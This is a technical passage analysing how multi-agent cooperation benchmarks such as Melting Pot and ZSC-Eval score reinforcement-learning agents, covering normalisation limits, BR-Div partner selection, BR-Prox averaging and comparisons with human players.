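Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiment for version 2.0, with three training runs per substrate instead of one. By then, A3C had changed enough to be renamed ACB, for "actor-critic baseline". The algorithm had ranked last in 2021, but now it came first, with V-MPO second and OPRE third.

The researchers' main hypothesis is that ACB benefited from PopArt, which rescales an agent's predictions of future reward so that the same learning settings can work in a game that awards a few points and one that awards thousands. In 2021 only V-MPO had PopArt, and in 2022 all three algorithms did. If the hypothesis is right, V-MPO's original lead may have had more to do with PopArt than with the rest of the algorithm. But the set of games had also more than doubled, and new computing hardware had forced the researchers to choose new learning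 settings. They suggest that these changes may also have affected OPRE's position. They had not tuned the algorithms carefully, and they warn readers not to treat the scores as a definitive comparison.

Prosocial agents still did worse than selfish ones on average, and were still the only ones to clearly beat random play in Clean Up. But Agapiou and colleagues now list Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Commons Harvest: Open among the games where prosocial agents did best, though they had done badly with strangers in all three in 2021. Version 2.0 had new scenarios for these games, and the agents had changed too, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. The 2021 results still show that a group can do well in training and badly with strangers, but they are weak evidence that sharing rewards generally causes this.

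Every algorithm scored close to random in three families of games: Collaborative Cooking (Melting Pot's version of Overcooked), Running With Scissors, and the capture-the-flag game. The low cooking scores are partly due to how the agents were trained. Most other Overcooked researchers give agents extra rewards during training for intermediate steps in making soup. Agapiou and colleagues left these rewards out so that they could use the same method for every game. Without them, agents rarely discover the full recipe. An agent that can't make soup will do badly with any partner who needs its help, so the low scores are weak evidence about its ability to coordinate.

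### From returns to scores

A return of 30 may be excellent in one scenario and terrible in another, so the published averages use normalised scores. For each scenario, the researchers take the worst and best returns among all the agents they tested and place every other return on a scale between them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

The random agent is supposed to provide the minimum and the exploiter the maximum. An exploiter trains in the test scenario itself, with the very bots that the other agents meet for the first time in the test, so it should come close to the best possible return. This works as intended for Stag Hunt with bots that play stag. The random agent got 2.7 and the exploiter 65.9, so the selfish OPRE agents' 34.1 becomes

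$$\frac{34.1-2.7}{65.9-2.7}\approx 0.50$$

and the prosocial agents' 16.4 becomes 0.22. Both groups could have done much better with these bots, including the one that seemed to generalise well.

But in version 2.0, exploiters did no better than random in 16 scenarios. Five of these were in Running With Scissors, a game of rock, paper, scissors with tokens. An exploiter trained with OPRE did well in those five, where the ACB exploiter had failed, so 11 scenarios were left without a useful upper limit.

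One reason is that some bots are too strong for a beginner to learn from. In King of the Hill, an exploiter loses almost constantly from the start, whereas agents in self-play begin with opponents as weak as themselves and improve along with them. The other reason is that exploiters are selfish. In Clean Up with three free riders, all four exploiters learned not to clean the river and earned nothing, even after training with those exact bots for up to a billion steps. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters who share rewards with each other would give a better upper limit in such games.

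When the exploiter fails, the best of the tested agents sets the maximum and scores 1, however badly it played. In that Clean Up scenario, the prosocial V-MPO agents set the maximum in 2021 with 28.4 apples each, so the prosocial OPRE agents scored 0.66 with 18.7. If a good policy had set the maximum at 200, those returns would have scored 0.14 and 0.09. ZSC-Eval's main score, BR-Prox, also depends on how well a specially trained agent does with each partner.

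The random agent can be an equally unreliable lower limit. In one Collaborative Cooking scenario from 2021, a single focal agent joined three competent bots in a kitchen where players could walk past each other. None of the algorithms had made any soup in training, yet the selfish A3C agents averaged 252, because the bots did the cooking and everyone shared the reward. The random agent averaged 248, and the selfish V-MPO agents, which had trained for a billion steps, averaged only 162. In 2022 the random agent outscored every other agent in the scenario with competent chefs, so its normalised score was 1. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

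In Coins, the random agent scores so badly that all the others look good by comparison. Two players collect coins in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour. If both players grab every coin they can, half of the coins each one takes are the other's colour, so each player loses an average of 1 point for every point gained and both end up around zero. If both take only their own colour, they keep all their points.

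Suppose, with invented numbers, that the random agent gets −100, the best agent gets 10, and an agent that takes every coin gets 0. The last agent's score is

$$\frac{0-(-100)}{10-(-100)}=\frac{100}{110}\approx 0.91$$

In Coins, an agent that earned 5 points, halfway between no cooperation and the best result, would score 0.95. Most of the scale covers the difference between playing randomly and playing without cooperating, so cooperation, which the game is meant to test, affects only the top tenth. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they noticed that none of their algorithms had learned to cooperate, although the normalised scores were high.

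For these reasons, raw returns are safer for comparing two agents in the same scenario. Averages over many scenarios need a common scale, but they mix scenarios that have good limits with scenarios that don't.

### What a high score rewards

Even with perfect limits, the focal return would measure how much the focal agents earn, not how cooperative they are. In Clean Up's scenario 0, for example, the best policy is to leave all the cleaning to the altruists. Agapiou and colleagues defend this policy in their description of the scenario, arguing that if the altruists leave the apples, the focal agents must eat them to maximize total welfare.

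That is a reasonable defence of harvesting, but harvesting doesn't show that an agent is cooperative. In scenario 0, an agent that checks whether the river needs cleaning will harvest, and so will an agent that never cleans, so the score can't distinguish them. The selfish OPRE agents scored 330.6 there, even though their population had let its own orchard die. Scenario 1, which includes free riders, does distinguish the two kinds of agent. A claim about cooperation therefore has to rest on the results from both scenarios, and averaging them could hide the difference.

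Some other scenarios reward exploiting partners more directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone visitor among unconditional cooperators does best by defecting, and Leibo and colleagues describe exploiting these bots as the visitor's objective. In Coins, an agent whose partner only takes coins of its own colour maximises its score by taking every coin, although the partner loses 2 points whenever the agent takes one of the partner's colour. Other bots in these games retaliate, and an agent scores better by cooperating with them. Always cooperating or always defecting therefore loses points in some scenarios. The agent with the highest average score would cooperate when its partners can punish defection and exploit the rest.

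The two secondary measures, the bots' average return and how equally they share it, give some information about what happens to the bots. For n bots with returns r₁ to rₙ, Leibo and colleagues calculate equality as

$$Q=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|r_i^{+}-r_j^{+}\right|}{2n\sum_{i}r_i^{+}}$$

where r⁺ is the return with any negative value replaced by zero. This is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. If three bots earn 20, 10 and 0, the differences between all ordered pairs add up to 80, and the measure is 1 − 80/180, or about 0.56. If all three earn the same, it is 1. Leibo and colleagues give its value as 0 when one bot earns everything, but the formula as printed gives 1/n, which is a third for three bots.

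In Melting Pot's scenarios, the bots earned more on average alongside prosocial focal agents than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had never learned to do the task properly and so gave the other players little help. The comparison excluded purely competitive games, where any gain for the focal agents is a loss for the bots, and scenarios where the focal agents outnumbered the bots.

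Equality among the bots usually didn't fall, but it dropped slightly in Chicken, the game of hawks and doves. The prosocial agents raised the bots' returns a great deal there, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that equality fell because not every bot could find a prosocial agent to exploit. The selfish agents did better on the main score. Among bots that always played dove, selfish A3C agents earned 70.2 and prosocial ones 26.4. Someone choosing agents to work among people might well prefer the prosocial ones despite their lower score.

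### Language models and faster simulators

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested a language-model agent in 30 of version 2.0's scenarios, with the original held-out bots. The scenarios came from four games: the two-player and eight-player versions of Running With Scissors, one of the cooking games, and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent used GPT-4, now several generations old, and its instructions contained no information about how the bots would play.

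The agent keeps a written list of guesses about each of the other players, such as "always collects rock". It asks the language model to predict the player's next move from each of its best guesses, and then checks the predictions. Each guess has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

$$V\leftarrow V+0.3\,(r-V)$$

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. If a guess starts with a value of 0 and its predictions are always right, its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. Above 0.7, the agent accepts the guess and plans around it until wrong predictions bring the value back down. The agent therefore needs about four correct predictions in a row to accept a guess, but it can drop the guess later if the partner changes.

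In two-player Running With Scissors, the agent's average score ranged from 12.9 to 63.8 across the nine scenarios, while OPRE's results from 2022 were all close to zero. In the cooking game, the agent averaged 628 with a skilled partner, 499 with a less skilled one and 427 with one that never moved. Agents trained in self-play with PPO, another standard learning algorithm, got 244, 86 and 0 with the same partners. Cross and colleagues think the PPO agents had learned only their own half of the job. OPRE earned the most overall in the Prisoner's Dilemma, possibly because it collected tokens more efficiently. The language model often crossed the map for tokens when others were close by.

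The language-model agent had advantages over OPRE in these comparisons. Its instructions included the rules of the game, it received the map as text, and a hand-written program found its routes. OPRE had to learn everything from images, without the extra training rewards that make the cooking game learnable. PlanReAct is a fairer comparison because it used the same language model, map and route-finder, but didn't keep a list of guesses about other players. Against bots that always repeated one move (rock, paper or scissors), the full agent averaged between 50 and 64 and PlanReAct between 13 and 16. Against a bot that always countered the agent's previous move, they averaged 23.2 and 21.1, a difference well within the uncertainty of five episodes each. Keeping track of guesses therefore helped a lot with partners who had a fixed habit, but had no clear benefit with this more responsive one.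 Each 1,000-step episode cost about $10, which may explain why there were so few.

The 2026 study of predicting a partner's intention, mentioned earlier, used Melting Pot's official bots. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the games in *SocialJax* to reduce the computing needed for training. They estimate that training on the original takes over 1,000 processors. Their nine games, mostly based on Melting Pot 2.0, run on GPUs, and training is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's own baseline code.

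Guo and colleagues' evaluation covers speed, returns, measures of cooperation, and diagrams that compare the payoffs of cooperating and defecting as more of the other players cooperate, but it doesn't list any held-out bots. DeepMind's bots couldn't run directly in the new games either, because they take images as input and the new games provide a grid of numbers. A good return in SocialJax's Clean Up is therefore closer to a Melting Pot training score than to a scenario score.

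SocialJax counts behaviours that Melting Pot's main score leaves out, such as how many patches of river the agents clean and how many apples they leave to regrow. The cleaning count would distinguish an agent that sometimes cleans from one that never does, as long as they play where the river needs cleaning. If altruistic partners already keep the river clean, an agent that wastes time cleaning it would score higher on this count than one that doesn't.

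## How does ZSC-Eval generate and select its partners?

ZSC-Eval trains up to 194 candidate partners on different rewards, then uses a calculation to pick a varied subset. Like SocialJax, it counts events, but it uses the counts to build its pool of test partners. Melting Pot's designers instead decide what each bot should do and then train it to do that.

Ideally, the pool would call for every kind of response that an agent might need. In *Quantifying Zero-Shot Coordination Capability with Behavior Preferring Partners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the ZSC-Eval paper, the researchers call a set D of best responses "diversity-complete" if it meets this condition:

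$$\text{for every policy }\pi'\in\Pi:\quad U(\pi',BR(\pi'))\ge\eta\;\Rightarrow\;BR(\pi')\in D$$

Here Π is the set of all possible policies, BR(π′) is the best response to a partner with policy π′, and U is the pair's return, averaged over the two ways of assigning them to the game's roles. If even the best response can't reach the threshold η, the partner counts as a saboteur and the set doesn't need to cover it. A game like Overcooked has too many possible policies to check them all, so ZSC-Eval uses Algorithm 1 to approximate the set.

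### A reward for each habit

Training more agents by the same method wouldn't add much variety. Wang and colleagues trained several populations with MEP, which rewards a population for varied actions. They changed the seeds, the settings and the design of the neural networks, but the populations still learned similar behaviour.

Algorithm 1 therefore gives each candidate its own behaviour-preferring reward, which is the game's reward plus bonuses or penalties for certain events:

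$$r_w(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{j}w_j\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

In this formula, s is the state of the kitchen, a is both cooks' actions, and r is the game's own reward, such as 20 points for a delivered soup. The term φⱼ is 1 if event j happens in that step and 0 otherwise. A positive weight wⱼ rewards the partner for event j, and a negative weight penalizes it.

The weights have two limits. None may be larger than B_max in either direction, and at most C_max of them may differ from zero. For Overcooked, Wang and colleagues set these limits to 20 and 3 and chose from the following values:

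| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Picking up a soup | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Putting an ingredient in a pot | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −20, 0 |
| Standing still | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Moving | 0 |
| Putting an onion, dish or soup on a counter | 0 |
| Taking an onion, dish or soup from a counter | 0 |

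The values allow 864 combinations, but only 274 give a weight to three events or fewer. Using the counters and moving never change a partner's reward. They are on the list because the researchers later use them to describe how the best responses behave.

Suppose a partner's only weight is −20 for delivering a soup itself. The penalty cancels the 20-point reward for its own deliveries, but it still gets the full 20 points when the other cook delivers. It will do best by helping to cook and leaving the serving to its teammate, so an agent that has always relied on its partner to serve will have to take over that job. A weight of 0.1 for standing still has a much milder effect, adding at most 40 points over a 400-step episode, the value of two deliveries.

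The game reward is meant to stop partners from sabotaging the game. Without it, the partner in the example would have no reason to cook and could avoid every penalty by doing nothing.

But the game reward isn't always strong enough. A standard soup takes three onions, so a partner with a weight of −20 for taking onions from the dispenser would lose 60 points to earn 20. In Coordination Ring, it can help in other ways while its teammate fetches the onions, but in Forced Coordination, the pair can't make any soup if this partner is on the side with the onions. A partner that gets 10 points for every onion it takes may also prefer filling the counters with onions to cooking them. ZSC-Eval also gives the game reward itself a weight of either 0.1 or 1, so some partners apparently value a delivery at only 2 points.

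Wang and colleagues drop any candidate that can't complete a delivery with its best response. No agent could succeed with such a partner, so including it wouldn't help distinguish good agents from bad ones. It would also make BR-Prox, ZSC-Eval's main score, impossible to calculate, because the score divides by the best response's return, which would be zero. The requirement is lenient, since a pair that makes very little soup can still pass.

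In the football drill, the weights for passing, receiving and shooting are each −5, 0 or 1, and the weight for goals is 1 or 5. A partner with −5 for shooting has a strong incentive to pass to a teammate who is in a position to score.

### Training a partner with its best response

In Overcooked, each candidate learns alongside one other cook. The candidate receives r_w, and the other cook receives only the game reward r. Each cook separately runs PPO, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much a policy can change in one update.

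ZSC-Eval looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player could increase its reward by changing only its own policy. In an equilibrium, the second cook's policy is a best response to the candidate, so a single training run can provide both a partner and its best response.

However, PPO may not reach an equilibrium. Each player learns from a limited number of episodes while its teammate keeps changing. Because PPO learns in small steps, it can also get stuck at a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would earn more. In Counter Circuit, for instance, a cook might keep carrying onions all the way around the counter because passing them across it only helps once the other cook has learned to pick them up. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues call the second cook's policy an approximate best response.

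ZSC-Eval expects separate PPO learners to work well enough because the game reward still encourages both players to cooperate. This is plausible for a partner with mild preferences, but less so for one whose bonus for taking onions competes with making soup.

The same reward can also produce different partners. In Coordination Ring, a pair might settle on walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and a training run yields only whichever direction the pair happens to learn.

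### Partners that call for different responses

Many of the candidates may be near duplicates. If 40 partners require the same behavior from an agent and one requires something else, the average score will mostly measure how well the agent works with the 40. Algorithm 1 therefore selects a smaller, more varied group.

Partners can behave differently and still call for the same response, so it isn't enough to choose partners that behave as differently as possible. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), who wanted better partners for training rather than testing, call these differences superficial in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*. In one of their games, two players on a five-by-five grid earn a reward by meeting in a corner. Two partners may take different routes to the same corner, but an agent that goes to that corner will do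 well with both. A partner that heads for a different corner requires a different response.

Rahman and colleagues measure this by letting each partner play with the other partners' best responses. If Cᵢⱼ is the return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j, their measure is

$$\sum_i C_{ii}+\sum_{i\ne j}\big[(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+(C_{ii}-C_{ji})\big]$$

Suppose meeting in a corner is worth 1 point. If two partners go to the same corner, every pairing earns 1 point and the measure is 2. If they go to different corners, each partner earns 1 with its own best response and 0 with the other's, and the measure is 6. Rahman and colleagues trained partners to maximize this measure. Agents trained with those partners did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal teammates than agents whose training partners came from methods that reward varied actions or movements.

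ZSC-Eval uses the same idea to select test partners, but it measures the difference between best responses by what they do. Each candidate plays with its own best response, and the researchers count how often the best response triggers each event on their list. The average counts per episode form a list of numbers, called a feature vector:

$$\theta_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Counting events takes ZSC-Eval 176 pairings for 176 candidates, while a full table of partners and best responses would take 176², or 30,976.

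### BR-Div as a determinant

The similarity of two best responses is the dot product of their feature vectors, Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For M partners, these similarities form an M × M matrix K. Wang and colleagues define the Best-Response Diversity, or BR-Div, of the M partners as its determinant. For two partners, this is

$$\text{BR-Div}=\det K=K_{11}K_{22}-K_{12}^2$$

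The two vectors, drawn as arrows from the same point, form two sides of a parallelogram, and the determinant is the square of its area. The determinant is large when the arrows are long and point in very different directions, and 0 when they point in the same direction.

In a simplified case with two events, filling pots and serving soup, each vector has length 1 after scaling. A best response that only fills pots has the vector (1, 0), one that only serves soup has (0, 1), and one that does some of both has (0.8, 0.6).

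| Best responses | Calculation | BR-Div |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 × 1 − 0² | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 1 − 0.6² | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 1 − 0.8² | 0.36 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 × 1 − 1² | 0 |

The last result shows a weakness of event counts. None of the events in ZSC-Eval's Overcooked list records direction. One best response could always walk clockwise round Coordination Ring and another anticlockwise, while both take the same number of steps and handle the same number of onions and dishes. Their feature vectors would be identical and their BR-Div would be 0, even though each would keep colliding with the other's partner. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had trouble with people in this kitchen for this reason. The measure used by Rahman and colleagues would detect the conflict, because the collisions would lower the return when the best responses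 swapped partners. ZSC-Eval's pool can include both clockwise and anticlockwise partners, but its selection method doesn't favour choosing both.

Wang and colleagues use a determinantal point process (DPP) to find a subset with a large determinant. A DPP draws subsets at random, each with probability proportional to its determinant. The three possible pairs of different best responses in the table have determinants of 1, 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 2. If the DPP draws pairs, it will therefore choose these with probabilities 0.5, 0.32 and 0.18, respectively.

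A DPP favours varied subsets but doesn't search for the most varied one. According to the documentation of max-div, a software package for choosing diverse subsets, a similar sampler's tenth draw is no better than its first. Wang and colleagues therefore draw many times and keep the subset with the largest determinant. In the example above, five draws would have about a 0.97 probability of including the best pair. With 176 candidates, there are about 6 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose ten partners, so repeated draws should find a varied subset but probably not the best one.

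### Does BR-Div choose better partners?

Wang and colleagues compared BR-Div with P-Div, which applies the same determinant to the partners' own event counts. They trained 176 candidates for Coordination Ring and used each method to select subsets of 2 to 15 partners. BR-Div's subsets had more diverse best responses than P-Div's subsets of the same size.

BR-Div's advantage in this comparison is unsurprising, because the comparison measures how diverse the best responses are, which BR-Div selects for and P-Div doesn't. The partners' behaviour is better evidence. In Coordination Ring, selection by BR-Div produced partners that used the counters more often. In Asymmetric Coordination, a larger kitchen that the researchers adapted from Asymmetric Advantages, it also produced partners that delivered soup on both sides. Wang and colleagues plotted the event counts for two other kitchens and judged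 the BR-Div selections to be the most varied there too.

ZSC-Eval also warns against comparing BR-Div between subsets of different sizes. Adding a partner multiplies the determinant by the squared length of the part of the new feature vector that is perpendicular to all the vectors already there. The determinant rises if that part is longer than 1 but falls if it is shorter, even though the new partner has added some variety.

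In the experiment, the values first rose with subset size and then fell, with some reaching 0. Wang and colleagues guess that the larger subsets included correlated partners. That may be true, but BR-Div must be 0 whenever there are more partners than features. The three best responses in the example are all different, yet for all three together

$$\det K=1-0.8^2-0.6^2=0$$

Three arrows on a flat page can't enclose any volume. More generally, K = ΘΘᵀ, where Θ is a table with a row for each of the M partners and a column for each of the m features. The rank of K, the number of its linearly independent rows, is at most m. If M is larger than m, some row of K must be a combination of the others, so the determinant of K is 0.

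Wang and colleagues don't give m, the number of features. Their Overcooked list has nine kinds of event, or 13 if onions, dishes and soups on the counter count separately, and the order reward may be one more feature. All of these totals are below 15, so a subset of 15 partners would have a determinant of 0 however varied the partners were. The determinant could also be close to 0 for somewhat smaller subsets, because event counts depend on each other. For example, a cook who puts more onions into pots usually makes more soup.

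Wang and colleagues also used this determinant to examine partners trained by MEP and by TrajeDi, another method that encourages variety, and report that these methods produced only eight diverse agents in a population of 15. If the event counts can distinguish only eight or nine independent kinds of behaviour, a method that produced more variety could have got the same result.

The limit may matter for the test pool too. The finished pools have 30 partners in Asymmetric Advantages and Asymmetric Coordination, and 20 in the other kitchens. If half of these are the less skilled versions that Algorithm 1 adds after selection, the researchers used BR-Div to choose 15 or 10 partners. BR-Div would have been 0 for every set of 15, unless the researchers used more features than they list, for instance by counting events separately for each starting position.

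### Frequent events count for more

Plain event counts also give too much influence to things that happen often. Suppose three best responses have these invented counts in a 400-step episode, with the remaining steps spent on other actions:

| Best response | Steps moving | Steps standing still | Onions passed over the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| C | 220 | 80 | 0 |

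B is a more interesting alternative to A than C is, because passing onions only works with a partner who collects them, whereas C only stands still a little less. But A and B have a BR-Div of 5 million, and A and C have a BR-Div of 36 million, so the DPP is about seven times as likely to select A and C as A and B.

The researchers could prevent this by dividing each count by how much it usually varies between candidates. Rescaling makes no difference if the subset has exactly as many partners as features, because it then multiplies every subset's determinant by the same number. For smaller subsets, it can change which partners the DPP selects.

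Wang and colleagues define the features as plain counts, but their results suggest that they scaled the counts or left out the most frequent events. BR-Div reached only about 40,000 in the comparison with P-Div. If the counts had included every step spent moving, even quite small differences between two best responses would have produced values in the millions, as they do in the example. But they can't have scaled every vector to length 1, because the determinant would then never exceed 1.

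### Less skilled partners

Selection by BR-Div leaves the pool with partners that have finished their training. To include less skilled ones, Algorithm 1 adds checkpoints, which are earlier versions of the selected partners, like Melting Pot's semi-skilled chef. ZSC-Eval has a rule for choosing the checkpoint, where π is the finished partner, π̇ is the earlier version and J is a pair's return:

$$J(BR(\dot\pi),\dot\pi)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}J(BR(\pi),\pi)$$

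If the finished partner earns 300 points with its best response, meaning its ideal teammate, the researchers look for an earlier version of the partner that earns about 150 points with its own best response.

However, Algorithm 1 selects the checkpoints before it trains best responses to them, so the researchers have to estimate the returns those best responses would earn. They could use the return the partner and its teammate were getting when the checkpoint was saved. But the teammate was still learning too, so a fully trained best response might earn considerably more, in which case the partner would be more skilled than the rule intends.

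ZSC-Eval adds the checkpoints to the pool without using BR-Div to select among them again. Some may have the same best response as the finished partner, only with less reward. Others may have a different one, for example if the partner hasn't yet learned to serve and its teammate has to.

Finally, the researchers train best responses to the checkpoints. This is easier than the original training because the checkpoints no longer change. In football, the ego agent can share the team with one or two held-out partners, and Algorithm 1 requires a best response to each combination. Wang and colleagues test each ego agent with 168 combinations of the six partners in the football pool.

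Researchers can download trained agents from *ZSC-Eval-policy_pool* (Leoxxxxh, 2024), a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. To test agents in a new game, they would have to write a list of events, choose the weights and train a new pool.

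## How far can ZSC-Eval's scores be trusted?

ZSC-Eval divides the ego agent's return with each test partner by the return that the partner's best response earns. Wang and colleagues call the resulting score Best-Response Proximity, or BR-Prox:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi)=\operatorname*{Aggr}_{i}\;\frac{J(\pi,\pi_i)}{J(BR(\pi_i),\pi_i)}$$

Here π is the ego agent, πᵢ is test partner i, J is a pair's average return, and Aggr is the method of averaging over partners. A ratio of 1 means the ego agent does as well with a partner as an agent trained specifically for that partner.

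Suppose the best response to a strong partner earns 100 points and the best response to a weak partner earns 40. Agent A earns 80 with the strong partner and 20 with the weak one, while agent B earns 60 and 40. Both agents average 50 points. Strong partners dominate this average because there are more points to win or lose with them. BR-Prox divides each return by the best response's return, so the upper reference point is 1 for every partner. A's ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65, and B's are 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.8.

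Raw returns also don't show how much better an agent could have done. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* reports the returns of seven methods tested with 12 held-out partners that had behavioural preferences. In one layout, the average returns ranged from 17.6 to 25.4. Without the returns of the best responses to these partners, a reader can't tell whether all seven methods came close to the limit or fell far short of it.

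*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, subtracts the agent's return from the best response's instead of dividing one by the other, and calls the difference cooperative regret. Agent A's regret is 20 points with both partners, so by this measure it does equally badly with each. A ratio gives weak partners a lot of influence. One extra soup, worth 20 points, raises the ratio by 0.1 if the best response earns 200 points and by 0.5 if it earns 40.

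Comparing BR-Prox scores between layouts is also risky, because an agent that does nothing can score well above 0 in some of them. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can make soup alone, so if a partner earns 100 points by itself and 200 with its best response, an idle agent that stays out of the way scores 0.5. The same agent would score 0 in Forced Coordination. To avoid this problem, Melting Pot's normalisation subtracts the worst return, but that return usually comes from a random agent, which causes other problems.

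A perfect score may be impossible because an agent doesn't know in advance which partner it will have. Wang, Nativi and colleagues describe a task in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. The best response to each succeeds every time, but an agent that doesn't know which teammate it has can only average 0.5 across the two. An Overcooked episode lasts long enough for an agent to learn about its partner, but the agent may lose points while it learns.

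### Averaging away the failures

Wang and colleagues combine the ratios using the interquartile mean. They sort the ratios, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. This protects the score from a few erratic ratios, which are likely when the denominator is small because a best response earns very little.

However, the score can leave out complete failures because it drops the bottom quarter of the ratios. If an agent's ratios with four partners are 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the ordinary mean is 0.625 and the interquartile mean is 0.75. The interquartile mean would still be 0.75 if the lowest ratio were 0.

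Using the interquartile mean instead of the ordinary mean can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent scores 0 with five of 20 partners and 0.8 with the other 15, while a rival scores 0.75 with all 20. The first agent has the higher interquartile mean, 0.8 to 0.75, but the rival has the higher ordinary mean, 0.75 to 0.6. The rival is surely the better choice for a team that can't choose its partners.

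Wang and colleagues recommend publishing interquartile ranges and 95% confidence intervals alongside the score. But an interquartile range covers the same middle half of the partners as the score. The average for the lowest quarter would be more useful because it would show how badly the agent does with the partners it handles worst.

### When the best response is too weak

BR-Prox depends on a best response that researchers can only approximate by training. Suppose the best possible return with a partner is 100, but the trained best response earns only 60. An ego agent that also earns 60 then scores 1.0 instead of 0.6, and one that earns 75 scores 1.25. A ratio clearly above 1 is a sign of an undertrained best response. But an ego agent that earns 45 scores 0.75 instead of 0.45, and researchers can't detect that error from the score alone.

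An undertrained best response to one partner magnifies the differences between the ego agents' scores with that partner, which can change their overall ranking. Their ranking with that partner stays the same, because all their returns are divided by the same number. The problem is probably worst in difficult kitchens, where training is more likely to get stuck.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on unfamiliar teammates, has a partial remedy. It trains a best response for each teammate, pairs every teammate with every best response, and takes the highest return that each teammate achieved. If the best response trained for one teammate earns 60 with that teammate, but a best response trained for another earns 85 with it, the denominator becomes 85. For 30 teammates, this takes 900 pairings instead of 30, but no additional training. The true maximum could still be higher. For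 some hand-written teammates in a foraging game, *JaxAHT* calculates the maximum exactly by using a pre-programmed optimal partner.

Two partners may follow the same convention even if one does badly with the other's best response. The library's designers point out that two partners with separate best responses may still produce similar play. The best responses may differ only because they are brittle, so that a small change in a partner's behaviour upsets them. In the library's own set of partners, however, the designers found that the pairs of partner and best response mostly behaved differently from one another.

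### Do people rank the agents the same way?

Wang and colleagues checked ZSC-Eval's results in a study with people. They recruited 152 participants through a university platform and kept valid data from 145, aged 18 to 35. About half had played the real *Overcooked*. Each person played one round of about a minute with each of seven agents, in both the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts. The order of agents and layouts was random, and participants knew the agents only by their hat colours.

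The seven agents came from self-play and six methods designed for unfamiliar partners. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) trains an agent with separate self-play agents and their earlier versions. MEP and TrajeDi train an agent with populations rewarded for variety. Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), adds partners that prefer certain events. COLE keeps expanding its population to handle agents that cooperate badly, and E3T creates a partner by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions.

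Wang and colleagues compared how five of these methods ranked with human partners and with three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives each method's rank, where 1 is best.

| Layout and partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
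| Coordination Ring, human imitations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit, people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit, human imitations | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With five methods, it is

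$$r_s=1-\frac{\sum_k d_k^2}{20}$$

where dₖ is the difference between method k's two ranks. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval's ranking differs from the human one only because HSP and FCP trade places. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.90.

A correlation of 0.90 between such short rankings is easier to reach by chance than it may seem. Five methods have 120 possible orderings. One matches the human ranking exactly and four others swap a pair of neighbours, so a random ordering has about a 4% chance of reaching 0.90. Self-play also ranked last with every kind of partner. If we take that result as given, only 24 orderings of the other four methods remain, and four of them reach 0.90, which raises the chance to one in six. The perfect match in Counter Circuit is stronger evidence, because it has a one in 24 chance on the same assumption.

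ZSC-Eval's advantage over human imitations rests entirely on one disagreement about two methods in Counter Circuit. MEP ranked first and HSP third with the imitations, but HSP ranked first and MEP third with people. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval's partners and the imitations produced the same ranking. HSP's high rank with ZSC-Eval's partners is also weaker evidence than it seems, because HSP trains with partners made in much the same way. The evidence against using self-play agents as test partners is stronger, since COLE ranked second in one layout and first in the other with them, but fourth in both with people.

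Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the agents by how well they cooperated, and the rankings generally agreed with the scores. Some agreement was to be expected, because participants could see the score during play and got a bonus of 5 yuan for reaching 160 points with any agent in a layout.

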